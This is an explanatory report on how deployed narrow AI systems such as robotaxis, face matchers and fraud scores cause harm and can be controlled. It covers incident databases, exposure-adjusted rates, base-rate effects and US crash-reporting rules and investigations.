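# The safety record and controllability of deployed narrow AI systems

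## What narrow AI, harm and controllability mean here

A narrow AI system is a computer system built for one kind of task. A robotaxi drives passengers around a city, a mammogram reader marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, a face matcher compares passers-by with a list of photographs, and a fraud-scoring system ranks benefit claims by how likely each one is to be false. Companies, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use such systems on the public. The systems' safety record is what people have documented about the harm that followed and about how much use went by without harm.

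*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, draws a similar distinction. It defines narrow AI as AI that focuses on defined tasks to address a specific problem, and general AI as AI that handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily. The language models behind chatbots are general by this definition, since the same model drafts letters, writes code and summarises contracts. So are the general-purpose agents that developers build on those models, which operate a computer over many steps towards a goal that a user has typed in. Other agents are narrow. ISO/IEC defines an agent as any automated entity that senses its environment and acts on it to achieve goals, which includes a robotaxi, but a robotaxi is narrow because driving is the only thing a customer can ask it to do.

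Some systems are hard to classify as narrow or general. A firm can take a general-purpose model and sell it as a tool for one job, such as sorting insurance claims. The tool can fail in ways that a purpose-built classifier cannot, for instance by inventing a document, so evidence about purpose-built systems does not automatically apply to it.

The record also includes systems that don't use machine learning. Some automated systems that have hurt people follow fixed rules written by programmers, such as sending a demand for repayment if declared income and tax records differ by more than a set amount. ISO/IEC class AI built on explicit rules as symbolic AI and contrast it with statistical methods, whose outputs carry a certain probability of error. The difference matters for harm because a mistaken rule gives the wrong result in every case the mistake applies to, whereas a learned model gets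 some share of its cases wrong. This report calls systems built on fixed rules "rule-based".

### Reliability, safety and controllability

Reliability concerns how often a system errs. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it in the usual engineering way, as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Whether a system counts as reliable therefore depends heavily on what is required of it and under what conditions. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a book on system safety, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did everything their designers specified, so they were reliable despite the collision.

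Safety concerns how much harm a system causes. NIST says a system should not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. That wording fits cars and scanners better than it fits a wrongful arrest or a benefit payment that never arrives. Leveson defines safety more broadly. For her, a system is safe if it has no accidents, and any event counts as an accident if it causes a loss that nobody planned and that people won't accept. This definition suits the whole range of narrow AI because the loss can include liberty or income.

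Leveson argues that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A chemical plant can produce its chemicals very reliably while it leaks toxic material into the surroundings. An operator can also prevent an accident by breaking the written procedure, which is unreliable behaviour but safe. Software that reads mammograms and often marks harmless shadows may take up a minute of a radiologist's time on each one, while software that rarely errs may still miss a tumour, so that the woman goes home undiagnosed.

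Controllability is the degree to which a person or another system can observe, take over, stop or correct a system in time to prevent harm. Acting in time is the hard part, and while a caseworker may have days to overrule a fraud score, a driver may have only a second or two to react. The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) requires a controllable system to make its state visible to whoever controls it and to carry out the instructions it receives.

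A power cut in San Francisco shows how much these qualities can differ within a single system. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has carried passengers in cars without drivers since 2020. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was 68% below that of human drivers across four cities, and 35% below it in San Francisco (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

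On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car occasionally requests confirmation from a remote worker before it crosses. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked and the remote staff fell behind. Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that city officials at a hearing the following March cited Waymo data listing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or longer.

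The city complained about delays. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The authority also counts at least 63 cars that had to be retrieved manually. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* gives the company's figure as 62. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold at least once.

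Crash rates don't measure any of this. Stopping to ask is the cautious choice for a single car at a doubtful junction, which is why Waymo introduced the check when its fleet was new. But when cars across the fleet stopped on the same evening, they blocked streets, and the people who needed them out of the way could not move them quickly. Leveson describes the general dilemma, in which designers sometimes have to choose between retreating to a fail-safe state and continuing at greater risk. In this case, stopping was the fail-safe state, and it caused damage too. Waymo can now instruct the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking. SFCTA noted that Waymo's representatives declined at the hearing to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, which is one of the first numbers one would want to judge whether another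 surge in requests would block streets again.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

An incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly or demonstrably contributed to harm or near harm, though each public database defines it slightly differently. Incidents are easy to count, but the counts are easy to misread without knowing how much the system was used. For example, 100 crashes reported by a robotaxi company amount to 100 per million miles if its cars drove 1 million miles, but one per million miles if they drove 100 million.

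Incident counts leave out exposure, the amount of use over which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven, patients screened, faces scanned or claims scored. Without it, even a trend can mislead. If a system becomes twice as safe per use while its use grows tenfold, it will produce five times as many incidents, and news coverage will reflect that increase.

A rate also has to be compared with a benchmark, which is the rate of harm or error without the system, usually that of human performance. IIHS counted 64 crashes of Waymo cars in driverless operation that a person would typically have reported to the police, over about 50 million miles. That is about 1.3 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate, so the human rate was about 4 per million. The imaginary company with 100 crashes in 1 million miles therefore crashes 25 times as often as people do, and the one with 100 crashes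 in 100 million miles crashes a quarter as often.

Exposure is often the harder figure to get. US rules require companies to report their automated cars' crashes but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but without mileage it could not calculate a crash rate for either company or tell whose cars were safer.

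The benchmark also has to count the same kind of event. Until the federal rules changed in 2025, companies had to log a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park as a crash. Human drivers report only about half of their crashes. IIHS reviewed 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and found that only 22% were serious enough that a reasonable person would probably have told the police. Comparing the raw total with police records would have made the cars look several times worse than they were.

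### One hundred wanted faces in a million

Systems that search for something rare can also raise more false alarms than correct matches, even when their error rates are low. Suppose police cameras scan 1,000,000 faces, 100 of which belong to wanted people. If the face matcher detects 90% of the wanted people and raises a false alarm for one in every 10,000 of the others, it will produce 90 correct matches and about 100 false alarms.

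The system flags 90 of the 100 wanted people. It also flags one in 10,000 of the other 999,900 people, or about 100. Officers therefore receive about 190 alerts, of which 90 are correct. The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value, and here it is 90/190, or about 47%. More than half of the people the system flags are innocent, although it classifies 99.99% of all faces correctly.

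In general, if *p* is the share of wanted people among those scanned, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

positive predictive value = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

The term *p* belongs to the crowd. With the same software and the same million faces, the value swings widely:

| Wanted people among 1,000,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
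|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

This is one reason NIST wants every accuracy figure to come with a test set that represents the conditions of expected use. A vendor who tests this same matcher on a collection in which half the faces belong to wanted people will truthfully report a positive predictive value above 99.9%, but that figure will be useless to a police force watching a railway station.

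Whether 47% is acceptable depends on how often officers are right when they stop someone without the system's help, and even more on what they do after an alert. When an alert is wrong, the person is barely affected if an officer compares the two pictures and lets them walk on, but is harmed if the officer arrests them because of the alert.

### The levels of driving automation

On the road, who is supposed to catch an error depends on how much of the driving the car does. The engineering association SAE International maintains the standard scale, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels:

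- **Level 0, no driving automation.** The human drives. Warnings and momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking, do not count as driving automation.
- **Level 1, driver assistance.** The car controls either its steering or its speed, as adaptive cruise control does, and the human does the rest.
- **Level 2, partial driving automation.** The car steers and controls its speed, while the human must watch the road and be ready to take over at all times.
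- **Level 3, conditional driving automation.** The car drives itself in specified conditions, but a human in the driver's seat must take over when it requests this.
- **Level 4, high driving automation.** The car does all the driving under certain conditions, without human supervision. Waymo's robotaxis belong here.
- **Level 5, full driving automation.** The car can drive anywhere and in all conditions. No such vehicle exists yet.

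Below, "driver assistance" means Level 2 and "driverless operation" means Level 4. The first term can be confusing because SAE International uses it as the name for Level 1, while ordinary usage extends it to higher levels. SAE advises against terms including "self-driving" and "autonomous".

A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can run at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 0 in town. It also describes the role that the designers intended for the human, so SAE International still counts a driver who stops watching the road as the driver. This is a problem for controllability at Level 2, where the attentive human is the safeguard. IIHS warns that monotonous supervision reduces attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Level 4 doesn't rely on an attentive human, so the car has to reach a minimal risk condition (a stable stopped state)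 by itself. Distant staff can provide remote assistance, which is advice given when the car requests it.

### The kinds of evidence

The first source of evidence is public incident databases, which cover every field where AI systems are in use but count incidents without recording exposure (how much the systems were used). Crash reports and device recalls come next. The law requires companies to file many of these, so fewer events are missing, but the mileage or the number of patients often is. Comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers provide both exposure and a benchmark, at least for the one company that publishes its mileage.

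For systems that flag people, such as face matchers and fraud scores, the best evidence comes from independent audits of their error rates. Medicine has clinical trials, which can be randomised so that patients are assigned by chance to care with or without the system. The patients treated without it then provide the benchmark.

Evidence about control is different. Operating data record how often people take over from a system and how long they take to do so. Investigations reconstruct individual cases in which someone had to stop or correct a deployed system. Oversight experiments show people a system's wrong outputs and measure how many they catch.

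## What public incident databases record

Carmakers and medical device makers have to report some failures to regulators, but most companies that deploy AI have no such duty. For face-matching software, hiring software or delivery robots, the public record consists mainly of what journalists have uncovered. Three databases collect that coverage, and they are most useful for learning what kinds of failures occur. Much of the growth in their incident counts comes from people using AI to make deepfakes (fake images, voices and videos of real people) rather than from failures of narrow systems.

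### How the databases collect incidents

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and the Collaborative invites people to submit even when they doubt that an event qualifies. Most submissions are news articles, though some are court filings, academic papers or social media posts. Human editors then decide whether a report describes a new incident, which gets its own number, or one already in the database.

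Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, has contributed 3,336 reports, more than half of the 5,866 submissions counted in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). What he decides to look for in a given month can visibly change the database's numbers.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically. The monitor takes clusters of articles about the same AI-related event from a news service called Event Registry, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. The software groups articles into one event only if they appear within about four days of each other, so the monitor may well count a crash again if a newspaper reports on it months later because the victim has sued.

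This helps explain why the monitor is so much bigger. When the AIID held 1,460 incidents, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, and by September 2026 the OECD put the combined figure at about 17,629. A search by Mengesha and colleagues shows how much of this can be repetition. They looked in the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm and got 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases were left after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The four-day window applies equally to robotaxis.

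Some entries don't describe harm caused by AI. The OECD's *AI Uncovers Dozens of Counterfeit Monet and Renoir Paintings on eBay* (2024) concerns a researcher who used AI to identify up to 40 suspected forgeries. If she was right, the AI system exposed harm done by forgers.

The third database is the AIAAIC Repository, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies. It accepts submissions from the public, as the AIID does. Because its name includes algorithms and automation, it could also cover rule-based systems that people might not think of as AI.

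### What counts as an incident

The AIID defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD defines it as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. These are injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting basic, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't is a hazard, which the OECD's monitor lists separately.

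The two definitions differ most over near misses. In August 2025 a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. The AIID counts this as an incident, but under the OECD's definition it would be a hazard if nobody was hurt. The AIID also accepts allegations of harm, whereas the OECD's definition requires that harm actually resulted. However, software that reads news articles can hardly establish whether it did.

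*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares these definitions with AIAAIC's, which also includes potential harm but refers to "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". That wording is a poor fit for long-running harms, such as a welfare system underpaying people for years.

Sidhu and colleagues also ask when repeated failures should count as one incident and when as many. The AIID is inconsistent on this. One entry covers the more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake over harmless images. Another covers Waymo robotaxis that reportedly drove into closed motorway construction zones in both Arizona and California. But two delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart have separate entries, perhaps because they belonged to different companies. Since an entry may involve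 one victim or thousands, the number of entries doesn't measure how many people were affected.

### How fast the numbers are rising

Booth (2026) writes in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, which is based on the AIID, that reports of AI incidents "rose 50% year-over-year from 2022 to 2024". By that wording, reports increased by 50% in each of the two years, so the 2024 total was 2.25 times the 2022 total rather than 1.5 times. Booth adds that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October.

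The database has since grown faster. It gained 101 entries from August to October 2025 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup* for those months), 108 in the following quarter, 109 from February to April 2026, and 148 from May to July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). By mid-November, the numbering on the AI Incident Database had reached 1828, 210 higher than three and a half months earlier.

These are dates of entry, though, and editors often add events years after they happened, so the yearly totals keep changing. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AIID updates its figures for past years as well as the current one. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. The OECD's figures support this, showing that incidents are getting more coverage but have fallen as a share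 of all news about AI.

The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify every incident in the AIID. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, after a steep rise since 2022. The share of incidents that someone caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to an AI system's lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period.

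Booth describes the same change by technology. Before 2023, autonomous vehicles, face recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in incident reports. Since then, reports of deepfake videos have outnumbered those involving all three combined.

### How far to trust the machine's labels

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of the method. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each classified 10 incidents under five schemes, then settled their disagreements to produce a joint answer. Eight language models classified the same incidents, and the team compared the models' labels with the joint answer.

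For the two schemes that rank incidents on a scale, the team measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A gap of three steps counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The two humans scored 0.56 against each other on the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, but only 0.31 on the severity of harm. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU scale.

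After the team rewrote the instructions for the EU scale, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, equalled or beat the human level of agreement on all five schemes. However, the team had refined the instructions on the same 10 incidents it used to score the model, and matching two people who barely agree about severity is a low standard. Charts of how severe AI incidents have become therefore deserve little weight.

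The two findings about what the entries concern are somewhat more reliable. "Lack of capability or robustness" is one of 24 subcategories of risk, and the models that fell short of the human level on subcategories did so by about one incident in ten, a difference that could easily be luck in a test of 10 incidents. The figure of one half for generated media comes from labels for a system's purpose, which the test didn't cover, but a hand count gives a similar answer. Atherton's groups for scams, political influence, sexual imagery and misuse of people's likeness contain 76 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026, or 51%. A few of those 76 involve no generated media, so the match is rough.

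### How many entries concern narrow systems

Judging by their titles, 27 of those 148 entries (18%) involve narrow systems, such as robotaxis, face matchers or software that sets rents. This count excludes chatbots, general-purpose agents, and tools for making images, voices or video, even when somebody used the tool for a single purpose such as fraud.

| Field | Entries | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
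| Robotaxis | 11 | Seven about Waymo, three about Zoox, one about Hellobike in China |
| Driver assistance | 1 | A fatal Tesla crash into a home |
| Other vehicles and robots | 3 | Two delivery robots and a US Navy vessel |
| Policing | 3 | Two wrongful arrests after face matches, and misuse of number-plate data |
| Prices and hiring | 3 | Fuel prices, rents and secret scoring of job applicants |
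| Welfare | 1 | Face checks that blocked access to grants in South Africa |
| Medicine | 1 | A stroke during sinus surgery |
| Public warnings | 1 | Earthquake alerts that underestimated a major quake |
| Other | 3 | Discord's moderation, lorry dashcams and a name reader at a graduation |

Four more entries are doubtful. They concern a humanoid robot that kicked a boy, a military targeting system, and software that companies allegedly used to select staff for layoffs or to replace nurses. Including them brings the total to 31, or 21%. A title can be misleading about the kind of software involved, so another reader might count a few more or fewer.

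In five of the 27 entries, the system may have worked as its makers intended. The two pricing programs, the hiring software and the dashcams are in the database because of what companies allegedly used them for, and the number-plate readers because sheriff's deputies allegedly looked up data for private or other improper reasons. The other 22 entries, 15% of the batch, are about systems that allegedly did their jobs badly. One of these may also not be a system failure, because the navy vessel reportedly capsized a support boat after receiving an inadvertent command.

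Atherton warns that the table's clusters, including autonomous vehicles, partly reflect what he researched, so the table should not be read as a ranking of dangerous technologies. Only six of the 27 entries give a date between May and July 2026, and one of the wrongful arrests dates from June 2021. The comparable groups (physical systems, public institutions and profiling) made up 21% of this batch, up from 16% (17 of 109 entries) in the previous quarter. A few weeks of extra searching for robotaxi stories could account for the difference.

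### Why the share of failures fell

The share of capability and robustness failures can fall even if their number does not, so the falling share does not by itself show that narrow systems have become safer. If the total number of incidents rises by 50% a year, a category whose count stays level loses a third of its share each year. Its share could fall from 45% in 2022 to 20% in 2024.

Booth reports that incidents in which malicious actors use AI, mostly to scam people or spread disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022. That much growth would reduce the share of almost every other kind of incident. The category for failures caused by lack of capability also doesn't measure narrow systems alone, since chatbots can fail for the same reason.

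Narrow systems may have become safer as well, but the database can't show whether they have without figures for how much they were used. Waymo announced 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026, according to posts that Mengesha and colleagues cite. Its cars covered about as many miles in those seven months as in all the years before, so its total number of incidents could have doubled without any rise in the rate per mile.

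Mengesha and colleagues show how much correcting for usage can matter. They estimated that American users' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations with a bad response therefore fell by almost half, even though the number of conversations with one rose by two thirds. The exact numbers are uncertain because the estimate extrapolates from OpenAI's own figures to other companies' chatbots.

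Reporters may also have grown tired of the subject. The first wrongful arrest after a false face match was widely reported, but a tenth may get only a paragraph in a local paper. Mengesha and colleagues list novelty among the things that make an incident likely to reach a database, and Booth notes that reports of discrimination fell in 2025. Reporters show little sign of tiring of robotaxis, since one that caught fire after driving over a firework still got an entry. Fatigue is more plausible for face recognition and scoring systems, though nobody has measured it.

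Delays in recording incidents could also exaggerate the fall. The two wrongful arrests in the May to July batch took place in 2021 and 2024, so the totals for recent years probably omit cases that lawsuits will later reveal. If deepfakes reach the database faster than wrongful arrests do, failures of narrow systems will always seem to be disappearing in the latest years.

The flood of deepfakes and scams is the best-supported explanation, and it is enough to produce a falling share by itself.

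### Which harms never reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions that an incident must meet before it becomes a database entry. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, record it, and tell someone who publishes it. The published account must then reach the database, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

An incident must pass all six filters to enter the database, so modest differences at each one compound into a large difference in what gets recorded. Suppose a robotaxi collision has a 90% chance of passing each filter and an unfair credit score has a 50% chance. About 53% of the collisions would be recorded (0.9⁶), but only 1.6% of the unfair scores (0.5⁶). The database would then show 34 collisions for every unfair score even if the two were equally common. The 90% and 50% figures are invented, and nobody knows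 the real ones.

Which incidents get recorded depends partly on language. Only three of the 27 narrow-system titles place the event outside the United States, in China, Turkey and South Africa. Atherton has tried to correct the bias towards English, first by searching news sources across the Balkans and then by working backwards through local coverage in Kosovo. As a result, 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Nearly all of these are about faked political videos and images. A similar search for failed welfare software in Indonesia or Brazil, for example, might turn up just as many entries.

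Harm that builds up slowly is even harder to find. A crash happens at one moment, in one place, often in front of witnesses. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. Each person loses a little, none can afford to investigate, and the company may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern. Mylius, one of the researchers behind the MIT classification, made a similar point to Booth about privacy and the erosion of rights, where single incidents look minor but the total harm is large.

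Victims often can't know that an AI system was involved. Job applicants can't complain about a score that the employer never mentioned. If mammogram software misses a woman's cancer, she will learn that she has cancer, and perhaps that a doctor overlooked it, but probably not what the software had marked. Near misses are even less visible, since the people who prevent the harm have little reason to tell a journalist. Atherton records a rare exception from February 2026, in which a sepsis alert, reportedly generated by AI, prompted potentially inappropriate fluids for a dialysis patient and a clinician intervened.

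Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound on most kinds of harm. That seems right for the AIID, where editors check the entries, and for the OECD monitor once duplicates and irrelevant entries, such as art forgeries, are removed. In medicine, though, the lower bound is close to useless, because it seems to include only injuries that are very hard to overlook. The one medical entry in the May to July batch concerns a patient who allegedly had a stroke because of faulty guidance during an operation.

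## What crash reports and device recalls show

US regulators collect crash reports on automated cars and adverse-event reports on medical devices in order to find faulty products. The records are therefore more useful for identifying particular faults than for measuring how dangerous a system is overall.

### Which crashes companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports under a Standing General Order since 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies only to companies on an attached list, which includes carmakers such as Ford, robotaxi firms, software developers and parts suppliers. Car owners and dealers do not have to report crashes under it.

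A listed company must report a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact. That window catches crashes in which the system handed back control, or the driver grabbed the wheel, at the last moment. The rest depends on the level of automation:

| What happened | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
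| A vehicle needed towing | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Damage above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | No report | Same deadline, but only if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

If a robotaxi dents a parked van and does $1,500 of damage, the crash must be reported to NHTSA, but the same crash need not be reported if the car was using driver assistance. Comparing the total number of reports for each would therefore make robotaxis look worse than they are.

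The duty to report a crash begins when the company learns of it, whether from the car's own data, a lawsuit or a newspaper, even if the company hasn't verified the account. The company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late or false reports, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit into compliance with the order (NHTSA, 2025).

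Companies can't report crashes they never hear about, and they are especially likely to miss crashes involving driver assistance. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that most Level 2 cars belong to private owners and that many record little about whether the automation was on. Some manufacturers receive data from the car almost immediately after a crash, while others depend on the owner to contact them and mention the automation. A carmaker with good data links can therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars crash just as often.

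### Why the order doesn't ask for miles

NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to say how many miles their vehicles drove or even how many vehicles they have, probably because NHTSA uses the reports to decide which crashes to investigate. An investigator who watches a video of a car changing lanes into a van can suspect a defect without knowing the fleet's mileage.

Trends in crash reports are hard to interpret without mileage data. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that NHTSA counted 118 crashes involving automated driving systems nationwide in January 2026, 88 in February and 31 in March. The drop could reflect better driving, fewer miles driven or late reporting.

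Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objected that the written account can be valuable for working out how a crash happened. Without it, an outsider may learn that a robotaxi hit a car but not which of the two changed lanes.

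The 2025 amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold and mostly stopped several companies from reporting the same crash. Both changes reduce clutter, but they could also explain a fall in reports after June 2025. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the amendment did little about underreporting.

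### What was left after IIHS cleaned up the reports

The older crash reports needed a lot of sorting. Working with reports from 2021 to 2024, IIHS researchers first removed hundreds of redundant records. They then discarded cases in which the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or no real crash had happened. This second step eliminated about a quarter of the reported crashes and left 736.

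The researchers used the impact, damage and injuries to pick out the 22% of crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. They counted a crash as police-reportable if an airbag had gone off, but not if somebody had complained of pain and left the scene. Waymo accounted for 89 of the remaining 159 crashes, and a human was supervising the automation in 25 of those 89.

The 22% figure depends on the researchers' judgement. Another team might have classified the reports differently, but the difference would have to be large to change the conclusion that most of them concerned minor bumps. Robotaxis also have expensive external sensors, so even under the new rules, a light knock can cause more than $1,000 in damage when the same knock to an ordinary car would not.

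IIHS had to discard the minor crashes for a fair comparison with human drivers, but they are still useful to NHTSA because they can help engineers find defects. Software that fails to detect a dumpster at walking pace may fail to detect something else at 40 miles per hour.

### Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

The longest federal record on driver assistance concerns Tesla, which has offered two Level 2 systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised). NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes marked with lights, flares or cones.

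Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls didn't do enough to prevent misuse. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. The recall's software update made warnings more prominent and could suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

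Four months later NHTSA opened a query into whether Tesla's update was adequate, because some cars had crashed after receiving it. The Digital Trends timeline, which runs to October 2026, lists no outcome. A recall can thus reach nearly every car without solving the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a similar query into Waymo's recall over vehicles passing stopped school buses.

Full Self-Driving is the subject of two further investigations. The first, which NHTSA opened in October 2024, concerns poor visibility from conditions such as glare and dust. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, and it now covers an estimated 3.2 million cars. Digital Trends cites a Reuters report that nine crashes, one of them fatal, led to the upgrade. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether the system detects poor visibility and alerts the driver "with sufficient time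 to respond". This bears on controllability because a driver can't compensate for blinded cameras without knowing about them.

The second investigation, from October 2025, covers 2.88 million cars and concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) lists 58 reports as the initial evidence, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of those crashes, a Tesla reportedly entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. The 58 reports show a pattern worth investigating, but they don't establish a rate because the number of miles driven is unstated.

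After a crash, it is often unclear at first whether the automated system was on. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. His statement was the main evidence that the system was on, and investigators hadn't confirmed it when Digital Trends published its account. A driver in that position has an obvious reason to blame the car, although being asleep is a poor defence. The car's logs could show whether Full Self-Driving was engaged.

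The same uncertainty applies to a crash in Harris County, Texas, where a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told deputies he was using driver assistance.

If the Fairfield driver was asleep, the car's safeguard against inattention also failed. Tesla monitors drivers mainly with a cabin camera, and according to its manual, this monitoring won't activate if the lighting is poor or if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. To judge the monitoring, one would need to know how often drivers stop watching the road without crashing, which the crash reports don't record.

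Like Tesla, Comma AI is under investigation over its driver assistance. It sells devices that run its openpilot driver-assistance software in other companies' cars. NHTSA opened the investigation after five crashes in which three people died, according to *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* (Castillo, 2026). These five crashes are weak evidence of how deadly a typical openpilot crash is, because Level 2 crashes reach NHTSA only if they are fairly serious, and the ones that prompt an investigation are likely to be among the worst.

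### Tesla's robotaxis and the Cybercab

Tesla also runs a robotaxi service with Model Y cars and the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal. NHTSA's questions about this service are at an earlier stage. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) reported on 4 September that the government had opened an inquiry into the Cybercab. NHTSA has required Tesla to explain under oath how it could certify that a car without these controls meets federal safety standards.

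On 9 October NHTSA also began considering a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis speed in school zones. The petition is based on three videos from social media and four incidents, none of which involved a reported crash or injury. According to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*, NHTSA hasn't yet opened a formal investigation and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to do so. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles, but this is an estimate because Tesla doesn't disclose the size of its fleet.

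Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four new crash reports from Tesla in July, one formally classified as a collision involving a remote operator. A Cybercab has no steering wheel, so its passengers depend more on the car's ability to stop safely and on the quality of any remote help than they would in a Model Y, which has the usual controls.

### Avride's 16 crashes with a human at the wheel

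Avride supplies robotaxis to Uber in Dallas and tests cars in Austin, always with an employee in the driver's seat who is supposed to take over if the software makes a mistake. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into 16 crashes that happened while the software was driving and an employee was on board. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury.

NHTSA's investigators watched a video of each crash and saw Avride's cars change lanes into other vehicles, fail to slow for stopped traffic and hit stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. The agency wrote that this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Jones (2026) reports in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that only one crash account mentioned the safety monitor trying to intervene.

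Avride replied that most of its cars had been moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the events, according to CarComplaints.com's *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*. The company also said that its incidents per mile had steadily declined. That may well be true, but it can't be checked from the federal crash reports alone because they don't include mileage.

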